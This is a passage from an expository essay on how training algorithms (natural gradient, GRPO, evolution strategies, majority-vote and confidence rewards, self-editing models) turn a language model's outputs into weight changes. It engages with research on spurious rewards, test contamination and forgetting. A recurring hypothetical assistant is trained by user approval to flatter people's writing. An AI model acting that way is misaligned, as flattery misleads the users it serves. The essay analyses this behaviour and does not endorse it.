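An ordinary gradient step treats equal changes in the weights as equally large, whatever they do to the output. The *natural gradient* instead measures a step by how much it changes the behaviour, which in this network means dividing the ordinary step by s. The first version's weights become 2.02 and 1.04, giving a product of 2.1008. The second version's become roughly 4.003 and 0.525, giving 2.1001. Both outputs rise by about 0.1, the learning rate times the size of the error, because the rule fixes the change in behaviour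 to first order. They differ slightly because each also includes the product of the two weight changes, which shrinks rapidly as the learning rate is lowered.

van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022), in *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems*, examined when this works in networks where many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. They proved that the resulting change in behaviour is independent of the realisation if slight changes in the weights can move the behaviour in every direction open to the model. Otherwise the rule gives only the part of the ideal change that the current weights can produce, and that part may differ between realisations.

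The two-weight network also illustrates the condition. It always outputs zero when its weights are 0 and 0, or 5 and 0. In the first case, a slight change in either weight alone leaves the output at zero, so the Jacobian contains only zeros and the natural gradient rule changes neither weight. In the second case, the rule raises b from 0 to 0.06, and the output for input 1 becomes 0.3. Two networks with the same disposition can therefore come to behave differently, even under the rule designed to follow behaviour.

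The natural gradient also requires a table with a row and a column for every weight. For a model with a billion weights, the full table would have a billion billion entries, so developers of large models use updates that need less computation. But the comparison shows that meshing depends partly on the training algorithm, because the same two networks, with the same behaviour and target, stay nearly together under one rule and separate under another.

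### How one lesson affects other replies

A language model has to respond to many requests with the same weights, so an update on one request also changes its replies to others. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied how such influence accumulates. Their method divides each small change into parts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the method to models that refuse harmless requests, writes it as

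change in log-probabilities ≈ −η × A × K × G

Suppose the company trains the assistant on a reply to Ann's story and then looks at its reply to Ben's poem. G is the error on Ann's story, which depends on the assistant's current probabilities for the story and on the target. A converts changes in the network's raw outputs for Ben's poem into changes in log-probabilities, and depends only on the assistant's current probabilities for the poem. K combines the Jacobians for the two requests and depends on the weights. It determines how much training on one request affects the reply to the other.

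Once the target is given, the assistant's disposition therefore fixes two of the three factors. Assistants with the same disposition can diverge in behaviour only through differences in K, except for a remainder that shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Swapping two internal units along with their connections leaves K unchanged, because K sums contributions from all the weights and their order doesn't matter. The swapped copy will keep behaving like the original through any amount of ordinary gradient training on the same data. Doubling one weight and halving another, as in the two-weight network, preserves the behaviour but changes K.

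In a special case, K hardly depends on the realisation. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) explains that in very wide networks with suitable starting weights and very small learning rates, K stays almost constant throughout training and is almost independent of which random starting weights the network received. Behaviour would then come close to having its own laws. But this result is about networks whose starting weights are drawn at random in a standard way. It doesn't cover every set of weights with the same behaviour, and a language model has usually been through long and varied training before a company adjusts its character.

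Evidence from language models is weaker and concerns a different kind of stability, that of a single model over time. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland confirmed that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during further training. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers can keep K nearly constant by penalising departures from the starting model. Two assistants could each have a nearly constant K and still respond differently to the same lesson, because their constants differ. To find out whether flattery meshes, researchers would need to compare separately trained assistants that flatter equally.

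### A different output from the same weight

In the examples so far, the outputs matched but the weights differed. To isolate the effect of an output, we need to hold the weight fixed and change the output. Suppose a learner has one weight, θ, and chooses between acts A and B. It chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the sigmoid function, so when θ is 0, each act has probability one half. The learner receives a reward of 1 for either act, and the learning rate is again 0.1.

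The program wants to raise the expected reward, which is p times the reward for A plus (1 − p) times the reward for B. The slope of a probability equals the probability multiplied by the slope of its logarithm. So the slope of the expected reward is the average, over the learner's random choices, of

reward × slope of the log-probability of the chosen act

This is the *policy gradient*. The program can estimate it from a single choice. For the sigmoid, the slope of the log-probability is 1 − p for A and −p for B. At θ = 0 these are 0.5 and −0.5. If the learner chooses A, the program adds 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 to θ, which becomes 0.05. If the learner chooses B, θ becomes −0.05.

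The old weight, the reward and the program are the same in both cases, so the choice explains why the next probability of choosing A is about 51.2% in one case and 48.8% in the other. This shows that a single output can change later weights. The example does not bear on the dispute over realisations, because in this learner every value of θ gives a different probability and no disposition has more than one realisation.

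The expected change in θ is zero, since the two moves are equally likely and cancel out. This makes sense because the acts earn the same reward, so the learner cannot improve by preferring either. The expected change is also zero at other values of θ, because the more likely act produces smaller moves. Any lasting preference would result from chance without selection, like genetic drift in biology. An observer who saw only one run might conclude that training favoured A, even though A and B earn the same reward.

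Developers usually reduce this kind of noise. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model produces several answers to the same request and the program compares their rewards. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) gives the formula for each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The program then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, as *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes. If every answer earns the same reward, the comparison favours none of them, and *GAE* (2026), which uses a version of GRPO in automated scientific discovery, skips the update. A learner trained this way would therefore not move to 0.05 or −0.05 when the rewards are equal.

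Under GRPO, one randomly sampled reply can still decide whether an update takes place, as long as rewards can differ. Suppose users always approve of the assistant's praise and never of its criticism, and the program compares four replies at a time. With three replies of praise and one of criticism, each reply of praise has an advantage of about 0.58 and the critical reply has one of about −1.73. If the critical reply had also been praise, all four advantages would have been zero and the program would have changed nothing.

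How often this happens depends on the assistant's disposition. If it praises 90% of the time, about 66% of groups contain only one kind of reply and produce no update. If it praises half the time, 12.5% do. Two companies with the same users and program could therefore see different amounts of change if their assistants began with different tendencies.

A negative score can also reinforce an existing disposition, because lowering the probability of one response can mainly raise the probability of whatever the assistant already did most. Suppose an assistant gives praise with probability 90%, mild criticism with probability 8% and harsh criticism with probability 2%, and has a separate adjustable number for each. If a harsh reply gets a negative score, the policy gradient lowers the number for harsh criticism and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability. With a step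 size of 1, praise rises to about 95.9%, while mild criticism falls to about 3.8%, even though no mild reply was scored.

Yi Ren's thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls such unintended shifts in language models the "squeezing effect". It links the effect to direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies and can lower the model's confidence in both. The thesis also describes how GRPO can damage a model's reasoning by penalising correct steps within a wrong answer. In a real network the shared weights modify all these effects, so the three-reply calculation is a guide to the direction of the change rather than its size.

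### Where behaviour enters other kinds of training

In imitation, the model's disposition affects the update through the error. For each possible next word, the error is the model's probability for it minus the target, which is 1 for the word in the example and 0 for every other word. If the word in the example is "wonderful", an assistant that gives it a probability of 0.9 has an error of −0.1 on that word, while one that gives it 0.2 has an error of −0.8. The weights then determine what else the example changes, which can include unwanted effects. Ren's thesis reports that imitation can raise a model's confidence in less-preferred answers.

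When developers train a model on a filtered set of its own outputs, the model's disposition affects the update in two ways. It sets the probability of each reply being sampled, and it affects the error the program computes when training the model to imitate the replies that passed the filter. Chance also matters, because the filter can keep only replies the model happened to produce. If the filter evaluates each newly sampled reply separately, the first update equals, up to scale, a policy gradient update with a reward of 1 for the replies it keeps and 0 for the rest. Once the text is in the training file, however, its origin doesn't affect the calculation, and the program would compute the same update if a person had typed the same words.

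Butterfield's simple model of selection, which he calls culling, resembles filtering. Individuals in the desired state survive, the others go to a "rubbish" state, and new individuals then appear at random. Filtering culls replies but not weights, so a reply's success affects the weights only through the Jacobian.

Evolution strategies, which score randomly altered copies of the model, do without the Jacobian. If εᵢ is the random noise in copy i and Zᵢ is how far that copy's score lies above or below the average, in standard deviations, then

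new weights = old weights + α × average of (Zᵢ × εᵢ)

where α is the step size. In the version by Qiu and colleagues, the program can regenerate each copy's noise from a random seed. Behaviour enters only as one score for each copy.

The method still does not select dispositions directly, because the program scores the dispositions of slightly altered copies, and which dispositions lie close to the current one depends on the weights. If the noise adds 0.1 to b in the two-weight network, the version with weights 2 and 1 gives an output of 2.2, while the version with weights 4 and 0.5 gives 2.4. The two versions behave identically without the noise, but their altered copies behave differently from each other, so the scores and updates will generally differ.

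In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained the same four-billion-weight model with evolution strategies and with GRPO. Accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 20.5% to 75.1% after 100 rounds of evolution strategies, and to 74.5% with GRPO. But evolution strategies moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO did, and in a direction almost at right angles to GRPO's. After training on four tasks in turn, evolution strategies had moved the weights 94 times as far.

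The explanation is that some weights, or combinations of weights, have no effect on the score. An idealised gradient method does not change these. Under evolution strategies they take a random walk, because the program adds noise to every weight and chance differences in score never quite cancel it. Hoy and colleagues derived a formula for how far such a random walk alone should move a model. For four billion weights, 30 copies and 100 rounds, it gives about 87. They measured 87.28, so nearly all the movement was unrelated to the task.

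The two trained models matched only on the tasks, so they aren't simply different realisations of the same disposition. After training on all four, accuracy on a separate test of general knowledge had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and risen slightly to 78.3% with GRPO. Weights that don't affect the training score can still affect behaviour elsewhere. Hoy and colleagues found that unintended changes on other tasks varied widely between repeated runs, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

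### Do active circuits get reinforced?

Some people who study language models make the stronger claim that training reinforces whichever internal circuits were active when the model produced the rewarded output. A circuit is a group of connected units that together do some job. If the claim is right, a reward strengthens the model's reasons for a reply as well as the reply itself. One hypothesis about the character of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus relies on this idea.

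The gradient for a connection between two units is the activity of the sending unit multiplied by the sensitivity of the score to the receiving unit's input. If either factor is zero, the gradient is zero. A weight with no effect on the score therefore stays the same, however active the units around it are. The gradient must also have the right sign for the word "reinforces" to apply.

Suppose three units influence whether the assistant praises a story. The first has an activity of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, so it makes praise more likely. The second also has an activity of 1, but its weight of −0.5 makes praise less likely. The third has a weight of 2 and would make praise much more likely if it were active, but its activity is 0. The weighted sum is 0.5, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of praise of about 62%. The assistant praises the story and receives a reward of 1. With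 a learning rate of 0.1, the program adds about 0.038 to the weight of each active unit and nothing to the weight of the inactive one.

The result supports part of the claim. Training didn't strengthen the silent circuit, even though that circuit would have made the rewarded reply more likely, so rewarding an output doesn't strengthen every possible route to it. But the opposing unit was active too, and training weakened its opposition by moving its weight from −0.5 to about −0.462. If the users had penalised the praise instead, the program would have weakened the first unit's support and strengthened the opposition, even though both units were just as active.

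An active unit can also gain influence without having contributed anything. A fourth unit with an activity of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0 would have had no effect on the reply, but the program would still add 0.038 to its outgoing weight, because a larger weight would have made the rewarded praise more likely. From then on, the unit would push the output towards praise. The weights leading into it would not change in this step, because changing its activity could not have affected the output while its outgoing weight was 0. They could begin to change at the next step.

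Whether the weights leading into a silent unit get a gradient depends on the type of unit. Many networks use units that output exactly zero whenever their total input is negative. A slight change in the input leaves such a unit silent, so its incoming weights get no gradient either. Smoother units let a small gradient through. In a real model, a unit that is silent for one word may be active for the next, and one reward typically applies to the whole reply. The circuits active at some point in a long reply could make up a large part of the network.

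The training program can move weights for other reasons too. Hoy and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser for their GRPO runs. AdamW carries over part of the gradients from earlier steps, so a weight can keep moving after its own gradient has fallen to zero. Many developers also set it to shrink all weights slightly at every step. The claim about active circuits fails altogether under evolution strategies, because an inactive circuit's weights drift at random while the program rewards something else.

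Where the claim holds, approving the same reply can change two models differently, even if both were equally likely to give it. People who credit a model's character with shaping its weights may not expect this. Suppose one assistant praises Ann's story because some of its units respond to good writing, and another is equally likely to praise it because some of its units respond to an author's hopes. The same approval then strengthens different connections in the two assistants. The reply and its probability cannot explain this difference, because it lies inside the networks.

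A defender of dispositions can answer that the two assistants would behave differently if Ann's story were bad. Dispositions cover all inputs, so on this view the different updates reflect different dispositions. This answer works whenever some request would reveal the difference. But two assistants could behave identically on every possible input, as the two versions of the doubling network did, and the same reward could still change them differently.

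## Models trained on signals computed from their own outputs

In ordinary training, scores come from outside the model, such as from users pressing an approval button or from an example that supplies the right word. Some researchers instead have the program calculate the score from the model itself. Such systems seem a promising place to look for a whole that acts on its own parts. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2024), two researchers at the University of Tokyo, claim to have built one in *Mental causation in a physical world*. They present a small neural network as the first working model of "self-causation", in which the cause and the effect are the same physical thing.

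### An error without an outside target

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi distinguish two kinds of downward causation. In the functional kind, the higher and lower levels are different physical things, as when the motor cortex controls a muscle or a stored program controls a processor. In the structural kind, the higher level is a whole and the lower level is its parts. Ordinary deep learning counts as functional because the training program compares the network's output with an outside reference, such as a label, a later piece of the data or a standard probability distribution. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi also class Ellis's examples as functional. By this standard, training the flattering assistant on user approval is functional.

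In the structural kind, the network's own functions must define the error. This takes more than one function, because comparing a function with itself always gives zero error. Applying two functions in different orders can give different results, and the difference can serve as the error. Suppose f doubles a number and adds one, while g triples it. Starting from 5, f followed by g gives 33, and g followed by f gives 31. The gap is 2 for every starting number. A program can adjust both functions to close the gap without anyone supplying a correct answer.

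Ohmura and Kuniyoshi tried this with images of the 26 letters in 12 fonts and seven colours. Their network encodes each image as two lists of 32 numbers, and another part of it turns two lists back into an image. One transformation replaces an image's first list with the first list of another image, and a second transformation does the same with the second list. If one list held the shape and the other the colour, the network could turn a red A into a blue B by changing either the shape or the colour first. The network re-encodes the intermediate image before the second change, so the two orders can produce different final images. The penalty is the difference between those final images.

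They trained the network with and without the penalty, from the same starting weights. In 100 comparisons, the median difference was 0.000176 with the penalty and 0.056 without it, about 320 times as large. Their test statistic has the highest possible value for two groups of 100, which means every result without the penalty was worse than every result with it.

### What the comparison tests

Switching the penalty on or off does not change the starting weights, so it is a clean intervention in Woodward's sense, and it shows that the penalty affected the later weights. But the penalty is a term in a training program that the researchers wrote. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, also needs no outside target, yet few people would call it downward causation.

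Ohmura and Kuniyoshi would answer that the size of a weight is a lower-level fact, whereas an equation between two functions cannot be described at the lower level alone. The example of f and g casts doubt on this. If f multiplies by a and adds b, and g multiplies by c and adds d, the gap between the two orders is

d(a − 1) − b(c − 1)

With a = 2, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 0, this gives −2. The formula contains only weights. Suppose the program uses half the square of the gap as its training score and a learning rate of 0.1. One gradient step then changes the four weights to 2, 0.6, 2.8 and 0.2, and the size of the gap falls from 2 to 0.88. For the letters network, the formula would be very long and would also include the images, but the program evaluates it by the same kind of arithmetic. An engineer has to decide which weights make up which function, but that decision is part of the network's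 design, like the structural relations in Symons's reply to Kim.

They also concede that Kim's exclusion argument would be correct if a higher-level property had to act directly on the lower level. They think feedback avoids the problem, because the neurons adjust their own connections to reduce the higher-level error. But then the lower level does all the adjusting, in response to an error that the weights and images already determine. Kim could ask what the error contributes beyond the weights and images, just as he could ask about flattery.

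The experiment also uses an outside target, since the full training score includes the difference between the network's final picture and the real second image. Without a term like this, the network could satisfy the penalty by turning every picture black, because the order of the transformations would then make no difference. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi leave open how a brain would come to have one equation as its target rather than another.

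Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) set a stricter condition in their later paper, *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*. They argue that if the equation never changes, the higher level is an epiphenomenon, meaning that it accompanies the lower level without influencing it. The letters network appears to fail this test because it had one fixed equation. To pass, a system needs higher-level laws that change the equation by changing a list of labels, which specifies which functions to combine and in what order. The labels do not supervene on the weights, so they can change while the weights stay the same.

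Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory and two types of feedback*, claim that this exempts their model from Kim's argument, because he did not consider a higher level made of several elements. The labels may well escape his argument, but because they are no longer a property that the weights give rise to, so their influence on the weights is not a whole acting on its own parts. In the version described in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025), a separate set of neural circuits changes the labels. One set of circuits controlling another looks much like the motor cortex controlling a muscle, which the 2024 paper classed as functional.

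### Rewarding the most common answer

Engineers built larger systems of this type to train language models on questions without supplied answers. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model's most common answer takes the place of the correct one. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had a model answer each question 64 times and took a majority vote. They then trained it with GRPO on 32 of those answers, giving a reward of 1 to those that matched the majority answer and 0 to the rest.

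Each model trained on a test's questions, without the answers, and was then marked on the same test. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, the Qwen2.5-Math model with seven billion weights rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Training on one mathematics test also improved its scores on others.

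Zuo and colleagues found that trained models outperformed the starting model's majority vote, even though majority votes were the only training signal. The program takes a new vote whenever the model answers a question again, so an improved model produces better targets for its own further training.

Majority voting gives a model's starting disposition more influence than user approval does, because the disposition can determine the direction of training as well as its speed. Users who prefer praise push every assistant towards it, and the starting tendency affects only the speed. Suppose instead that training uses majority voting, and a model answers a certain question with 12 in 60% of its attempts and with 15 in the rest. With 64 attempts, 12 wins the vote more than nine times in ten, and training makes it more common. A model that starts out answering 15 in 60% of its attempts will usually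 move towards 15, although the question and the training program are the same.

The program cannot tell which of the two models is right. According to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most frequent answer to a hard question may reflect a systematic error, and voting discards any information in the minority answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when the winning answer leads narrowly, and its method rewards an answer only when agreement is strong. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two sources of error. First, a small sample can produce an unrepresentative winner. Their method, which makes smaller changes when the vote looks unreliable, matched or beat the best rival in 24 of 30 tests. Second, the answer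 the model would give most often in unlimited attempts can also be wrong, and they conclude that nobody can generally detect this without outside information.

### Rewarding confidence

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) presents Intuitor, a method that removes the vote as well. It uses GRPO but replaces the outside reward with a measure of the model's confidence. At each word, the measure compares the model's probabilities for the next word with a uniform distribution, in which every word is equally likely. The further the probabilities are from uniform, the higher the score. With only two possible words, probabilities of 90% and 10% would score about 0.51, while 60% and 40% would score about 0.02. The program samples several replies to a question, scores each one and makes the more confident replies more probable. The paper calls this process a "self-reinforcing learning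 loop".

The signal from an approval button depends only on the text a model produced. Intuitor's score also depends on the probabilities of the words the model could have produced instead, which are part of its disposition. Two models with the same disposition would get the same score for the same reply, though their updates could differ. The score is connected with truth only to the extent that the model is already more confident when it is right.

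### When random rewards improve a model

A more surprising experiment shows how much a model's existing habits can contribute. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics questions with GRPO, using progressively worse rewards. One version rewarded correct answers, another rewarded only answers that matched a known wrong one, and another rewarded replies at random.

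Qwen2.5-Math-7B began at 49.4% on MATH-500. After 300 steps, it had gained 29.1 percentage points with rewards for correct answers, 24.1 with rewards for wrong answers and 21.4 with random rewards. Rewarding the starting model's majority answer, computed once and then kept fixed, added 27.1 points. Most Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and some got worse.

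Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from something already in the model or in the training method. Shao and colleagues traced much of it to the model's habit of writing Python code when solving problems. The model could not run the code, so it wrote down the result it expected. Before training, 65% of its replies contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. Under random rewards, the share with code eventually rose to 95.6%.

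The more frequent use of code cannot by itself explain the whole gain. If code had become that common but replies with and without it had kept their original accuracy, the overall score would have risen only to about 59%. Across the different rewards, Shao and colleagues attribute 58.3% of the average gain to questions on which the model switched from ordinary language to code. They describe the habit as a case study and note that the model also repeated itself less, which may have helped.

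They also tested the habit directly by making the untrained model begin every reply with a sentence about using Python. This raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% with no change in the weights, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another experiment, they started with a reward for any reply that put its answer in the requested format. When they withheld that reward from replies containing code, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving. When they applied the same restriction to rewards for wrong answers, it still gained as much on MATH-500, though less on harder tests. So the habit was responsible for some of the gains but not all of them.

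Under the plain policy gradient, random rewards produce no expected change in a model, because every output earns the same reward on average. GRPO adds a rule called clipping, which can make random rewards favour some outputs over others. The program often makes several updates from one batch of replies, and clipping stops it from pushing a word's probability further once that probability has moved by a set proportion. If the proportion is 20%, the limits for a word with a probability of 1% are 0.8% and 1.2%. For a word with a probability of 90%, the lower limit is 72%, but the upper limit is 108%, which no probability can reach. Random rewards can therefore keep pushing the likely word up but can push it down only so far, and over many updates this favours what the model already does most often.

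Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. Without clipping, code use and accuracy no longer rose reliably, and individual runs improved or got worse by chance. They left the exact mechanism for future work in the first version of their paper, but gave clipping as the explanation in the revised 2026 abstract. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a related effect, in which clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

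TTRL may rely on similar habits. When Shao and colleagues ran it on ten models, the Qwen models improved strongly, but models from other families often did not. Zuo and colleagues had reported gains for several of those families, including a rise from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Shao and colleagues measured the same model at 36.8% before training, rather than 43.9%, so the two teams did not use identical procedures. Until someone reconciles their results, it is unclear how widely majority voting works.

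### The dispute over memorised tests

Other researchers suspect that Qwen models had seen the test questions before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also tests random and inverted rewards, and attributes unreliable results in this kind of research to contaminated data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the rewards activate a shortcut to memorised answers, and looks for the network layers responsible. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which is debatable because a switch to code could produce the same pattern.

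Some of Shao and colleagues' results fit the suspicion that the gains come from memorised answers. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions were written after the model's training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the changes under the other rewards ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5. But the model stayed accurate when the researchers changed the numbers in familiar questions, which is harder to explain by memorised answers alone. In their revised abstract, they warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect a real improvement in ability.

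This dispute matters more for improving a model's mathematics than for explaining what shaped its weights. Whether the model already tended to write useful code or to recall stored answers, that tendency did not come from the rewards, and training strengthened it. The comparison between Qwen and Llama cannot show that the tendency alone explains their different results, because the models also differ in their weights and design. The clipping experiment shows that the same tendency can have different effects under different training programs.

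### A model that writes its own training data

A model's output has a more direct role in SEAL, the method described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Zweiger, Pari and colleagues gave a model a passage and asked it to list several implications. They then trained the model on the passage together with its list, called a self-edit, and tested the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the text again.

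A second loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five self-edits. The program tried each one in a separate update, kept the one that led to the most correct answers and trained the model to imitate it. This is filtering, but unusually, each self-edit is scored by how its weight update affects the model's answers. Each trial took 30 to 45 seconds, much longer than checking an ordinary answer.

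After two rounds, Qwen2.5-7B answered 47.0% of the questions correctly when it learned from one passage at a time. The table also shows the results when it learned from 200 passages together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's self-edits, before the second loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and text by the larger model GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
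| Passage and self-edits after the second loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Zweiger and colleagues also let a small Llama model choose how to train itself on visual puzzles. Its self-edit specified how to rotate or flip the examples, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and which parts of the text should count towards the error. After the model practised making these choices, its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5% of attempts. Settings worked out by hand solved every puzzle. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected as solvable.

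SEAL is a clear case of outputs affecting later weights, since different self-edits led to measurably different models. Zweiger and colleagues point out that a self-edit's reward also depends on the model's weights at the time, because the same text can help one version of a model more than another. Scores from an earlier version go out of date, so they always tested self-edits on the current version.

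The model's control over itself is still limited. People supplied the passages, the questions and the correct answers. Zweiger and colleagues chose this because they think training on majority votes or confidence is limited by the model's existing ability to judge its own answers. They suggest that a future model might write its own test questions. Their model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it was trained on new ones. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), which builds on SEAL, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any computer code. In practice, both projects let the model choose only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure uses these to update the weights.

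### Which systems meet the Tokyo criterion

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's 2024 criterion requires that the network's own functions define the error, without any outside reference. Random rewards don't meet it because the coin toss comes from outside the network, and SEAL doesn't meet it because its rewards depend on answers that people wrote. The letters network meets it in only one of the two parts of its training score.

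TTRL comes closer, since nobody gives the model the right answer. But its target is the answer that wins a vote among sampled outputs, so it depends partly on random draws. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi require an equation between functions that holds for every input, and they say explicitly that inputs and outputs do not supervene on the weights. Intuitor avoids the vote, but it measures the model's probabilities against a uniform distribution. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi classify training towards a standard distribution as functional, so Intuitor seems to fail as well, even though the Intuitor paper describes the method as needing no external supervision.

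None of these systems clearly meets the stricter condition of 2026, that higher-level laws independent of the lower level must change the equation itself. In SEAL, the small Llama model did something similar when it chose which parts of the text counted towards its error, but its weights and the random draws produced that choice.

Meeting both conditions would not give a system powers beyond those of its parts. Removing outside answers makes the reductionist's task easier, because a replay of TTRL or Intuitor needs only the starting weights, the questions, the random numbers and the program. A replay of the flattering assistant's training also needs the users' approvals, which it leaves unexplained.

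## Experiments comparing a model's own outputs with other training text

A model can reach a given score on a task by imitating text that someone else wrote, or by producing its own replies for a program to score. Researchers can test whether selecting outputs is a separate route to new weights by checking whether the two methods produce different weights at the same score, and whether those weights behave differently on other tasks. Many researchers compare forgetting, the damage that training on one task often does to abilities the task does not use.

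### Equal gains and unequal losses

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Imitation and reward-based training used the same requests. For imitation in mathematics and chemistry, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o wrote the example answers, and the researchers kept only those with a correct final answer. In the reward-based runs, a reply scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. To measure forgetting in the language models, the researchers gave them six unrelated tests, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming.

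Because the result depends on settings such as the learning rate, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs each achieved between performance on the new task and on earlier tasks. At equal scores on the new task, the reward-trained models kept nearly all their earlier performance, while the imitation-trained models lost much more. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even a small gain from imitation came with a sharp loss of earlier performance.

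Their explanation is that on-policy training keeps a model close to its starting probabilities. They measure closeness with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and a model starts out giving A 60% of the time, B 20% and a wrong answer 20%. If the program discards the wrong answers and fits the model to the rest, the model will give A 75% of the time and B 25%, keeping their three-to-one ratio. The divergence is 0.22. Training on examples that all give B would make the model equally accurate, but the divergence would be 1.61.

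Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the probabilities that always produce a correct reply, the filtered ones are closest to the original model's. They also prove that repeated policy gradient training ends at the correct model closest to the original, under conditions that they concede real networks may not meet. Small policy gradient steps favour replies that are already common, so in practice they could push A's share above 75%.

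The researchers tested the explanation on a small network that had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and could answer with any digit of the same parity. The network had also learned to recognise pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured forgetting by how much worse it became at that. Across hundreds of runs with both methods, the KL divergence on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the distance the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

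In another test, the researchers trained the network by imitation alone. For each digit, they calculated which correct labels would change the network's existing probabilities least, and trained it to imitate those. The network forgot less than it did under reward-based training. Supplied examples can therefore preserve old abilities at least as well as a model's own outputs, if they are chosen to stay close to the model's existing probabilities.

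### Authorship, failures and the use of the score

Reward-based training and imitation differ in several ways, including who writes the training text, how failures are treated and how the score is used. To attribute a difference in results to the model's own outputs, researchers have to change who writes the text and keep the other two factors the same. The methods in these experiments combine the three factors as follows.

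| Method | Who writes the text | What happens to failures | How the score enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | People or another model | Left out | At most decides which examples to keep |
| Filtering once | The starting model | Left out | Decides which replies to keep |
| Filtering in rounds | A recent version of the model | Left out | Decides which replies to keep |
| Rewards of 1 or 0 | The current model | Add nothing to the update | Multiplies each reply's contribution |
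| GRPO | The current model | Become less probable | Compares replies to the same request |
| SimPO | Other models | Become less probable | Sorts replies into good and bad |

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four of these methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO and training with rewards of 1 or 0 both use the current model's replies, but only GRPO makes failed replies less likely. The two methods preserved old abilities about equally well. SimPO and ordinary imitation both use text from other sources, and only SimPO uses failures. These two caused similar amounts of forgetting, more than the first two did. In this experiment, forgetting depended on whether the training text came from the current model, and using failures made little difference.

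Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion weights. In one case, they trained the largest Llama model on general-knowledge questions. Imitating a bigger model's answers raised its score by 11.1 percentage points but lowered its scores on other tests by an average of 38.5 points. Training with rewards but without GRPO's comparison between replies raised the score by 8.6 points, and GRPO raised it by 14.6 points, both with no loss on the other tests. Removing the penalty for drifting made little difference in most cases.

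The experiments also varied how recent the model's own text was. When the starting model wrote all the examples and a filter kept only the correct ones, the trained model still forgot a great deal. When the model wrote fresh examples before each pass through the questions, it forgot little or nothing, and its accuracy was similar to or higher than that of a model trained by ordinary imitation.

Neither study fully isolates the effect of how the score is used. Unlike rewards of 1 or 0, GRPO uses failures, but it also gives a success more weight when successes are rare. A cleaner test would keep GRPO's weights on successes and ignore the failures.

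Who wrote a training text can affect the update only through the text itself, because the program would compute the same update whoever had written it. Two experiments are consistent with this. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model to imitate the outputs of a reward-trained model, and the imitator matched the original's balance of learning and forgetting. Chen and colleagues trained models on replies saved from a GRPO run and found only slightly more forgetting than in the run itself.

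The effect of training text seems to depend on how well it fits the probabilities of the model that trains on it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model to imitate the answers of a large Qwen model. The Gemma model lost performance on a much wider range of tasks than the smaller Qwen model, which beat the reward-trained models on one unrelated science test.

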